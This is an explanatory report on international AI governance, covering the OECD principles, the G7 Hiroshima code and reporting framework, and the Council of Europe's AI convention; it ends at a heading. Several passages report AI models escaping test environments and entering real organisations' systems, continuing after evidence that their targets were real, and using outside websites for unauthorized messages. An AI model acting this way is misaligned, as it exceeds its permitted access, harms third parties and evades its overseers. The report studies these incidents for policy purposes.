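# Agreeing on AI principles between countries, and keeping out unsafe AI made abroad

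## How harm from foreign AI crosses a border, and what a state can do about it

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through national law or, in the European Union (EU), through law that the member states share. But a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and people almost everywhere use them. A country can therefore supervise its own developers closely and still suffer harm from a system built or run elsewhere. Economists call an effect on outsiders a spillover, and in AI policy the term means harm in one country from AI developed or run in another.

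Governments have tried to limit harm from foreign AI in two ways. They agree on common rules with other countries, ranging from a page of principles to a treaty, or they set conditions at home on what foreign firms may sell or offer, up to an outright ban. Both approaches concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. How well either approach can work depends a good deal on how the harm enters the country.

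### Four routes

Most people use foreign AI through a hosted service, such as a chatbot, that runs on the provider's computers and that users reach over the internet. If a chatbot gives a resident dangerous medical advice, the harm occurs in the resident's country even though the computers are abroad. This case is still fairly easy for a regulator to handle, because the provider is an identifiable company that usually wants to keep its customers and can change the service for every user in a country overnight.

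An open-weight model offers no such point of control. Anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves) and run it on their own machines. The maker cannot switch those copies off or correct a fault in them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, used a Chinese model on its own machines to fight an intrusion by OpenAI's models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A country that shut out such foreign models would lose uses like this one. But an importing country cannot assume that the maker's government has tested the models its residents download. The US administration told developers in August 2026 that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company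 during testing* (2026). Theft can have much the same effect on a model that its maker never meant to release. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that a model is a digital file, which a thief can copy exactly and carry off on ordinary consumer storage.

AI also arrives inside physical goods such as cars, toys and hospital scanners. The state can inspect these goods at customs and hold the importer responsible for them, but an inspector may learn little about the AI by examining the product. Trager and colleagues warn that global supply chains can make AI products nearly impossible for a regulator to understand, unless regulators in different countries can rely on each other's standards. The product may also contain no AI to inspect, if a firm only used AI to design a part or run the factory.

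In the remaining route, AI harms people from outside their country without being imported, so they need not have bought, downloaded or visited anything. Phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and propaganda can reach people in any country. Trager and colleagues add the case of a chemical or biological agent designed with AI's help in one place and released in another. Criminals have already used AI this way. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which AI agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Google's investigators traced it to somebody who was apparently after money.

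These routes can combine. A fraudster may download an open-weight model in one country and use it to defraud people in another, where the government has no local download to regulate.

### Models under test that entered real systems

Examples of the outside route in which nobody intended harm emerged in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three outside organisations. The models were carrying out a staged break-in against a fictional target as a security exercise. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them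 access.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters reported that one of its models had entered another company's systems after Irregular, an independent firm that runs security tests for AI developers, mistakenly left the model with internet access. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during another test run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, adds that Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real. One of Anthropic's models also stopped at that point, but another continued after identifying its target as real.

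A state that relied on its own companies to report these intrusions might have waited a long time to learn of them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed them. In one incident, the company harmed was not the model's target. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth intrusion, which dated from January and came to light only in August.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its makers intend. It withdrew that reading in September. Its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly continued with the task. When the company rebuilt a similar exercise as a simulation, the worst-behaved model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the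 time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far those rates carry over to real conditions, and thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The tested models also lacked the safeguards that it puts on released ones. The cause matters for spillover because one supplier can fix a misconfigured test, but a tendency in the model is present in every country where the model is used.

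It is unclear how many of these intrusions crossed a border. Anthropic did not name the organisations or their countries, and the European Commission, which is preparing formal investigations, has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A milder case seems to have crossed several borders. According to Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, investigators found messages from OpenAI's agents on sites belonging to the University of Toronto and to two Polish tech workers, and on wikis whose host lives in Austria.

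### Why one country's strictness is not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries develop frontier AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of an accident that harms all ten. If an accident in one country doesn't change the chance of an accident in another, the chance of a year with no accidents is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. Each country therefore faces about a 9.6% chance per year of being harmed by at least one accident.

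If one country halves its own risk to 0.5%, the total falls to 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.995), or about 9.1%. Even if that country closed its AI industry, its residents would still face a risk of about 8.6% from the other nine. If all ten halve their risk, the total falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

The careful country does all the work for its half-point improvement, and nine others benefit equally without doing anything, so each has a reason to wait for the rest to act. Strict rules in one country can also encourage lax rules in another. Trager and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which states that expect lax regulation to give their firms an edge loosen their rules in turn. In the invented example, if the careful country's risky work simply moves to a neighbour and raises the neighbour's risk from 1% to 1.5%, the total returns to about 9.6%, where it started.

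The 9.6% figure assumes that accidents in the ten countries are independent. The test incidents are a reason to doubt that, because problems in one firm's test set-up lay behind the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google. Accidents with a common cause tend to happen together, which makes a year with at least one of them less likely than 9.6%. At the extreme, if the ten accidents always happened together or not at all, the joint risk would be only 1%. But correlation also makes acting alone look even less useful. In the extreme case, a single country that halved its own risk would not change the total, because the other nine would still have their shared accident at the old rate.

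The other simplification, that every country contributes an equal share of the risk, has the opposite effect. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but if one country contributes a 5% risk and the other nine contribute 0.5% each, the total is about 9.2%. The large country can lower that to about 6.8% by halving its own risk. AI development is uneven in roughly this way, so strict rules in the United States or China could do much to protect everybody, while a country with no frontier developers has no risk of its own to cut.

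### The instruments

What a government can do about other people's developers starts with agreement. Its lightest form is a set of shared principles, which is normally soft law: a commitment between states that carries no legal obligation. A government that ignores soft law breaks no rule that a court could enforce. In exchange, states can settle it quickly and revise it easily. A treaty does bind the states that ratify it, and it is slow. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment working paper from 2024, takes the view that *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024)

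 carries in its name: the world will get a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions with none of them in charge. Scientific assessment, civilian regulation and military questions need different members, and for many AI issues the paper thinks a convention impossible in the short and medium term. It expects early progress to come from non-binding declarations instead. It also concedes the price, which includes gaps, duplication and governments that take their business to whichever body suits them.

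Technical standards are more detailed. They specify, for instance, how to test a model or what to record about it. They become compulsory only when a law or contract refers to them.

Principles, standards and treaties can in theory address every route by which harm crosses a border, including AI that acts from abroad, because they work through the developer's own government before anything crosses. Trager and colleagues note that training a model takes far more computing power than running one, so acting early also means there are fewer places to watch. But an agreement protects other countries only as far as the developer's government acts on it.

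A market access rule needs no foreign government's consent. It is a condition that a product or service must meet before anyone may sell or use it in a country. The machinery comes from product safety law. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker, or an independent body, shows that a product meets the legal requirements, typically through tests and technical documents. A foreign provider may also have to appoint an authorised representative, a person inside the market who answers to the regulator. Governments can spare firms repeated testing through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's tests or certificates. (Jurisdictional certification, which certifies that a country regulates AI adequately instead of certifying each firm or product, is a more ambitious relative.)

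These rules suit physical goods and hosted services. With open-weight models, they can bind a company that builds a product on one, but can hardly bind a private person with a copy on a hard disk. A state can't use them to refuse entry to AI that acts from outside its borders, because no one applies to bring that AI in. A check at the point of sale would also have come too late for Anthropic's incidents, which happened in tests that the company runs before release.

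Some laws nevertheless have extraterritorial reach, meaning they apply to people or firms outside the country that made them. Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki to pass messages, though the EU's AI Act may have required it. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI. This kind of reach depends on the firm having European business to lose, which a criminal gang does not have.

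A cruder option is blocking, in which a government orders internet providers or app stores to cut off a service. This works against hosted services, except when users get around the block. The government can also block the page where people download an open-weight model, but this does not remove the copies they already have. It can filter some traffic from attacks launched abroad, but only until the attacker switches to a new address.

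Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, does not depend on a sale, so in principle it covers all four routes. In practice, a victim must notice the harm, identify who is responsible and find a court that can reach that party's assets. Of the outside cases, liability may fit the test incidents best, because the developers are known and wealthy and have admitted what happened. It offers much less against an anonymous fraudster or the distant publisher of a model that somebody else misused.

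Export controls on inputs, above all on specialised chips, aim to stop or slow the building of dangerous systems abroad. Like agreements, they apply to every route by which harm crosses a border, and they act before the harm begins. They don't affect models that already exist. Trager and colleagues also doubt whether future advances will always need the newest chips, since better algorithms may let teams with older hardware build harmful systems. Only countries that make the chips, or the equipment used to make them, can impose these controls. Most countries make neither chips nor frontier models, and they depend heavily on what they can persuade other governments to accept for protection against AI that acts from abroad.

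## The OECD principles and the G7 Hiroshima code

Governments reached their first agreement on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich democracies that now has 38 members. In May 2018, an OECD committee decided to convene a group of more than 50 experts, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the result on 22 May 2019, according to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

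Forty-two countries initially adopted the OECD principles, including six non-members, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. China belongs to the G20 but has not adhered to the OECD Recommendation itself.

The Recommendation contains five principles for everybody who builds or runs AI:

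- AI should serve inclusive growth, well-being and the environment.
- Developers and operators should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe, under foreseeable misuse as well as in normal use.
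- Developers and operators should be accountable, which includes keeping track of data and decisions and managing risks throughout a system's life.

The OECD also recommends that governments invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally, for instance on technical standards.

Ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, largely because of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). They added passages on misinformation and deliberate misuse, and said that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also put more weight on making different countries' rules compatible. But no clause makes a government accountable for harm that developers in its country cause abroad.

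The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents at the time of that revision, including the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), so the total is now at least 48. Adherence is soft law, though the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry out the text. The responsible committee must report on progress within five years of a revision, and at least every ten years after that. The text provides no way to complain about a government that does nothing. The 2024 review did conclude that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, though the committee that proposed the Recommendation also wrote the review. (The OECD calls the Recommendation an intergovernmental standard; whether trade law would treat it as an international standard is a separate question.)

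### The definition of an AI system

The Recommendation's clearest legal effect has come from its definition of an AI system. The definition covers machine-based systems that work out from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect their physical or virtual surroundings. The OECD settled the current wording in November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, and the Act's definition is very close to it. The OECD says the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use the definition.

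The wording spread because a legislature that wants to regulate AI has to define it, and using a definition that dozens of governments have already accepted avoids an argument. Firms also benefit, because software that counts as AI in one country will probably count as AI in another.

But the definition can cover a spam filter as well as a frontier model, so a legislature that wants special duties for the most capable models needs a further definition. Governments have not agreed on one. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI, or of some narrower class such as generative AI, in seventeen jurisdictions. Just over two thirds of these definitions leave out the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose.

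### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, turned to the most capable models in 2023. It started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit that May and released a code of conduct on 30 October, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The code is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and supporting technical standards. Schwab and colleagues describe the Hiroshima Process as the first multilateral instrument to select systems by what they can do.

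At first, nobody outside a company could easily tell whether it followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring this, and the OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, which opened in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as how a company tests for risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Many ask whether the organisation does a certain thing and leave room for an explanation. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete if the information is already available.

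On 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Some organisations reported in both years, so about 44 have taken part. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each reported twice, and the OECD (2025) named Google among the first participants. Many of the others are far from developing frontier AI, including Paris's public transport operator and a Korean preparatory school.

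The list includes no reports from Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese developer. Companies based in China were not eligible for the first round. According to Bogen and colleagues, participants had to be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of states that works with the OECD) or a country that adheres to the Recommendation, and China is none of these.

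According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to report using version 2.0 of the reporting form. About 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Mistral and Amazon had pledged but had no 2026 report on the list, although Amazon had reported the year before.

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and the results were fairly encouraging. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards, according to a summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Several participants said that filling in the form had improved co-ordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, saying it could penalise honesty.

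Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on its models, which makes the reports hard to compare. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let an outsider judge whether the tests worked. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and linked to their own policy documents instead.

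The OECD does not check any of this before publishing it. A report therefore shows a regulator in another country only what the company chose to disclose, and the regulator can't rely on it as evidence that a model is safe. Version 2.0 reduces the confusion by asking different questions of model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026) calls it an improvement, but points out that a company could describe its process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces. The paper proposes that companies report against a fixed list of controls and say which risk each control addresses.

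### Whether common principles produce common rules

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, can be used to test this, although they did not design it for that. They chose twenty jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer: the EU and nineteen others, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. Sixteen belong to the group of states that support the Hiroshima Process. At least eleven adhere to the OECD Recommendation, since ten are OECD members and the EU has joined the Recommendation in its own right.

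Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills published up to 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped to extract much of the material, and the researchers checked its output against the original texts. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding.

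The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in all four areas, so governments seem to agree on which subjects need attention. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

The ten OECD members in the sample are the most useful to compare, because all have been committed to the same principles since 2019. South Korea has passed a general AI law with duties for developers. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none binds developers of general-purpose models. Japan has 25 provisions, none of which is binding law. Chile has only one bill, before its legislature since 2024, and Switzerland has only prohibitions in a non-binding document.

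Even the two jurisdictions that set their rules by a property of the model use different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can contest this. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and requires the model to meet two other conditions as well. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but below South Korea's threshold.

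Schwab and colleagues arrange the differences along four axes, one of which is whether failing to report a serious incident has any consequence. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions set both a deadline and a penalty or other consequence for missing it, and outside the EU no model provider has a binding duty to report. The European Commission received OpenAI's report on the wiki incident, but most other governments in the sample would have had no rule of their own that let them demand one.

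Some governments write rules for AI in general, while others add AI to the existing rules for banks, courts or online platforms. The second approach is quick because the regulator already has power over the firms. But an AI failure that causes no suspicious payment, data breach or service outage may not trigger any duty under the existing rules.

Testing is another point of difference. The EU requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it. Britain, Japan and Canada have built public bodies that test models with the companies' agreement. Singapore and India publish methods for others to use, and Australia and the United Arab Emirates lean on authorities that already supervise or buy from the firms concerned. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. (The mapping is inconsistent about South Korea: its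 detailed findings include a binding Korean testing duty that reaches developers, while its abstract says that no such duty exists outside the EU.)

Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. A regulator can test for a forbidden capability before a model's release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. More than half of the prohibitions (56%) specify no way to detect a breach, and none defines a level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to mount cyberattacks, although these are the dangers most likely to cross a border without anybody importing the model. Some countries may deal with them in defence and security rules, which the researchers left out.

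The mapping has other limits. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample deliberately, so it doesn't represent the world, and it omits the United States and China. They built their categories partly from EU, OECD and G7 texts, which favours the EU in any comparison. They also coded what documents say, which can differ from practice. For example, a Japanese expert told them that firms read a ministry's guidance as an order. Above all, nobody can observe what these countries would have done without the OECD principles, and their rules might have been even further apart. Still, the evidence rules out the strong claim that governments that agree on principles will write similar rules without further work.

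In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025, published online January 2026) consider what that further work might be. By regulatory interoperability they mean deliberate overlap and consistency between different authorities' rules, so that firms can trade more easily but can't just choose the mildest regulator. They think the number of texts has itself become a problem. One dataset they cite contains more than 1,400 international standards related to AI, and firms are unsure which to follow. A government that writes another set of rules may improve on the old ones, but it also increases the number of texts firms have to sort through.

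Their advice comes from four earlier efforts at compatibility, in nanomaterials, European environmental data, telecommunications and the web. Two of the lessons are to settle definitions and measurements early and to build trust through verification. The OECD definition fits the first piece of advice well, while the Hiroshima reports fall short on the second. The analogies may flatter regulators, though. A browser that ignores the web's shared protocols won't load pages, so its maker soon hears about it. A government whose AI rules clash with its neighbour's may notice nothing, since foreign firms bear much of the cost. The study's plan for governments also runs to five years, which is a long time in AI. (Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funded the work, and Google would benefit from compatible rules.)

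### The argument over soft law

The first argument for soft law is speed. The OECD needed a year for its principles, and the G7 produced its code within six months of the Hiroshima summit. When generative AI made the OECD's definition look dated, the committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023 and the OECD's council adopted it on 8 November. Few legislatures could amend a statute that quickly, especially if they had to agree the change with dozens of others.

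Soft law also attracts many countries. Bogen and colleagues count 57 in the group that supports the Hiroshima Process, far more than the G7. They probably join because it requires little of them. That is a weakness, but membership still gives officials in all those countries a common vocabulary. Supporters can add that voluntary practices sometimes become firm expectations. Schwab and colleagues cite one practitioner who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments turn into shared tests and then into market expectations that work much like regulation. Speakers at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 saw the Hiroshima questions more as a stopgap. Hersey (2025) reports in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that they thought voluntary reporting had brought patchy results and legislation might be necessary.

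There is decent evidence that non-binding rules can change behaviour inside a country. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues conclude that such guidance works because the regulator already supervises the firms and can cause them trouble. The OECD has no such power over a developer. It can't take away OpenAI's licence to operate, and the importing country often can't either.

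Vague wording makes the problem worse. Under the Recommendation, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, and many of the other provisions apply only "as appropriate" or where technically feasible. The United States has adhered since 2019, yet its government decided in 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its planned voluntary safety tests. A country worried about those models might object, but it could not cite a sentence in the Recommendation that the decision violates, and the OECD cannot penalize violations.

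The gaps in membership matter most for spillover from AI made abroad. The United States accepts the OECD principles but has no legal duty to apply them, and China is connected to them through the G20's version. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries without frontier developers can strengthen their own law without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to forbid, for instance by attaching consequences to their evaluation bodies' findings.

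## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the OECD and G7 texts, it would bind every state that ratifies it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including all 27 EU members, but it is separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, and it was not in force.

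A Council of Europe committee had worked out possible elements of a treaty by December 2021, and the member governments then told a second committee to write one. They also let the EU and eleven observer states negotiate, according to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). The states were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China did not take part. 68 people from civil society and industry took part as observers. The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD.

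### What a party has to do

The convention places duties on governments and does not directly bind companies. Most articles require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures (Council of Europe, 2024). The word "maintain" lets a government count laws it already has, and administrative measures or guidance can also be enough. The drafters intended to make existing human rights effective where AI is involved, not to create new ones.

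Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They bind parties to different degrees. A party must have measures to ensure accountability for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it need only promote reliability "as appropriate". For safe innovation, the convention only calls on parties to set up supervised environments for testing new systems.

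Article 16, on managing risk, is more detailed. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, taking account of how severe and likely the harm is. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system is first used and after significant changes.

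Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to refuse someone a benefit. Under the convention's rules on remedies, there must be documentation of how the system works and how the office uses it. The applicant must be able to get enough of that information to contest the refusal, and must also be able to complain to a competent authority. But a party to the convention owes these remedies only so far as its other international obligations already require them, so the practical gain depends on which human rights treaties it has joined.

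Each party must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home. A conference of the parties can exchange information, recommend how to interpret the convention, consider amendments and help to settle disputes. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies.

This is more than the OECD asks for, since a government with no measures on AI risk would be in breach of the convention. It would be much harder to show that a government with weak measures was in breach.

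### Private companies

Negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States pressed to keep them out of the treaty's compulsory part, while the European Commission wanted them in. Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

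According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to companies, and Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. No other signatory had a declaration on record in October 2026.

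The second option is loose, since the drafters accepted that it need not involve legislation and that voluntary measures can count. It seems a government could therefore encourage its developers to follow the Hiroshima code and present that as its appropriate measure. Other parties might object that this does not fit the convention's purpose, as Article 3 requires, but nobody has defined what would fit. Since private companies build nearly all frontier models, the choice of option largely determines whether the treaty's detailed duties apply to those models.

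### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether by a government agency or a company. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The EU had little reason to resist this exemption. As the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (UE) 2026/1080 del Consejo* (2026) explains, the AI Act has a similar exemption, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

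The national security exemption depends on how a system is used, so a model that serves both an intelligence agency and a bank is still covered when the bank uses it. Ordinary police work is also covered unless national security is at stake. National defence is outside the convention altogether. The drafters took that exclusion from the Council of Europe's own statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit, so they had less room to negotiate it.

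The convention exempts research until a system is available for use, with an exception that looks more important since the summer of 2026. It still applies if people carry out "testing or similar activities" in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The tests in which models at Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems may well have met that condition, at least where the models could reach personal data. A government could reply that a properly isolated test could not cause such interference, and that the misconfiguration was an accident. That reply seems weak, because the exception depends on how the test was actually run. The duty to exchange information also explicitly covers risks that arise in research.

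### What critics and defenders said

Civil society groups asked the negotiators to drop the broad exemptions for companies and national security. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, campaigned for the treaty's ratification but urged governments to commit to covering the private sector in full. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called the draft a missed opportunity in March 2024, although it had staff in the EU's delegation. It worried that the provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently.

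The Council of Europe's leadership answered that the text struck the right balance because governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed to it. The drafters also had reason to keep the text general, because the parties have different legal systems and the principles must apply to uses of AI that nobody has foreseen. They expected that governments choosing the looser option for companies would change their approach as their own regulation developed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was more enthusiastic. Eunews' *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted* quotes her as saying that "EU law goes global".

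Only the EU has promised to use the AI Act to implement the convention. Switzerland, which signed in March 2025, has chosen sector-by-sector rules instead. BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, from a Swiss university of applied sciences, describes the alternative of holding Swiss firms to the same requirements as EU firms. This could have eased their access to the EU market, but would have meant much denser regulation.

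The argument for the compromises is that they bring in more countries, but the results so far are modest. Five of the eleven observer states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed, and none of the five has ratified. Under general treaty law, a state that has only signed should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it is not bound by the treaty's specific duties. The concessions on companies have therefore secured an American signature without obliging the United States to manage the risks of frontier models.

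### Why it is not in force

To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database recorded only the EU's ratification, dated 15 May. This counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe.

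The EU has also made the three required ratifications from Council of Europe members harder to get. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' ministers meet, decided in April 2026 that only the EU should become a party. It reasoned that the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act and other EU law that only the EU has the power to join. This leaves 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members to supply the three ratifications. Fifteen of them have signed, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. The four missing ratifications could come from three of these states and, for example, Japan. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

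The conference of the parties will face a dispute over how many votes the EU gets. The EU will ask for 27, one for each member state. If the convention started with five parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes, or about 87%. The parties must adopt the conference's rules by consensus, so any of them could block the EU's request. If that happens, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join the convention as well.

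Countries that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, need an invitation to join. The Council of Europe can issue one only after the treaty is in force and only if every party consents.

### When the harm comes from abroad

Even if the convention were in force, it would place no duty on a non-party whose developer had caused harm. A party could rely only on its own powers. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest the convention comes to a market barrier. It covers uses of AI wherever the system was made, but it does not require a party to impose a ban.

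A government could cite that clause to explain why it blocked a foreign chatbot for manipulating voters, for example. But it could have blocked the chatbot without the treaty, and the clause does not release it from its obligations under trade law. The convention contains no trade measures and, as the Council of Europe notes, does not expressly regulate the market aspects of AI. It encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with its terms, which may be useful when a neighbouring country is willing to cooperate.

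A government has more options when the harm comes from another party to the convention. Suppose a company in one party tests a model that breaks into hospital systems in another. The second government could ask for information under Article 25, which directs parties to share what they know about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. It could also compare the first government's conduct with that government's declaration on private companies and its reports to the conference, and ask the conference to help settle the dispute.

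Each of these steps depends on the other government's co-operation. Parties share information only "as appropriate", and no article sets a deadline for reporting an incident. The harmed government cannot make the conference meet unless a majority of the parties, or the Council of Europe's ministers, ask for a meeting. It cannot send inspectors, because each party appoints the body that oversees its compliance. It also cannot use the convention to take the other government to court without that government's agreement, because Article 29 provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that both sides choose.

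The hospital's patients might try to complain to the oversight authorities in the developer's country. The convention's term "persons concerned" is not limited to residents, which helps their argument. But the convention requires remedies only where existing human rights obligations require them, and it does not settle the disputed question of how far a state owes such obligations to people outside its territory.

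Even a clear breach would carry no penalty. The conference may restrict a state's participation if the state has left the Council of Europe after seriously violating that organisation's statute, or if the organisation has cut ties with a non-member on similar grounds. The convention does not list a breach of its own terms as a reason. Any party can leave on little more than three months' notice. The parties could add inspections or firmer duties on frontier models through a later agreement, which the convention expressly allows. However, an amendment to the convention itself would take effect only once every party had accepted it.

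## The United Nations process and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China and most developing countries are outside the OECD Recommendation, the G7 code and the Council of Europe's convention. In October 2023 the United Nations (UN) set up an advisory body, whose final report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024), examined participation in seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. The seven G7 countries had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries had taken part in none.

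Two efforts now reach more countries: the UN process, which is open to all 193 UN members, and the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China is setting up in Shanghai.

### UNESCO and the General Assembly

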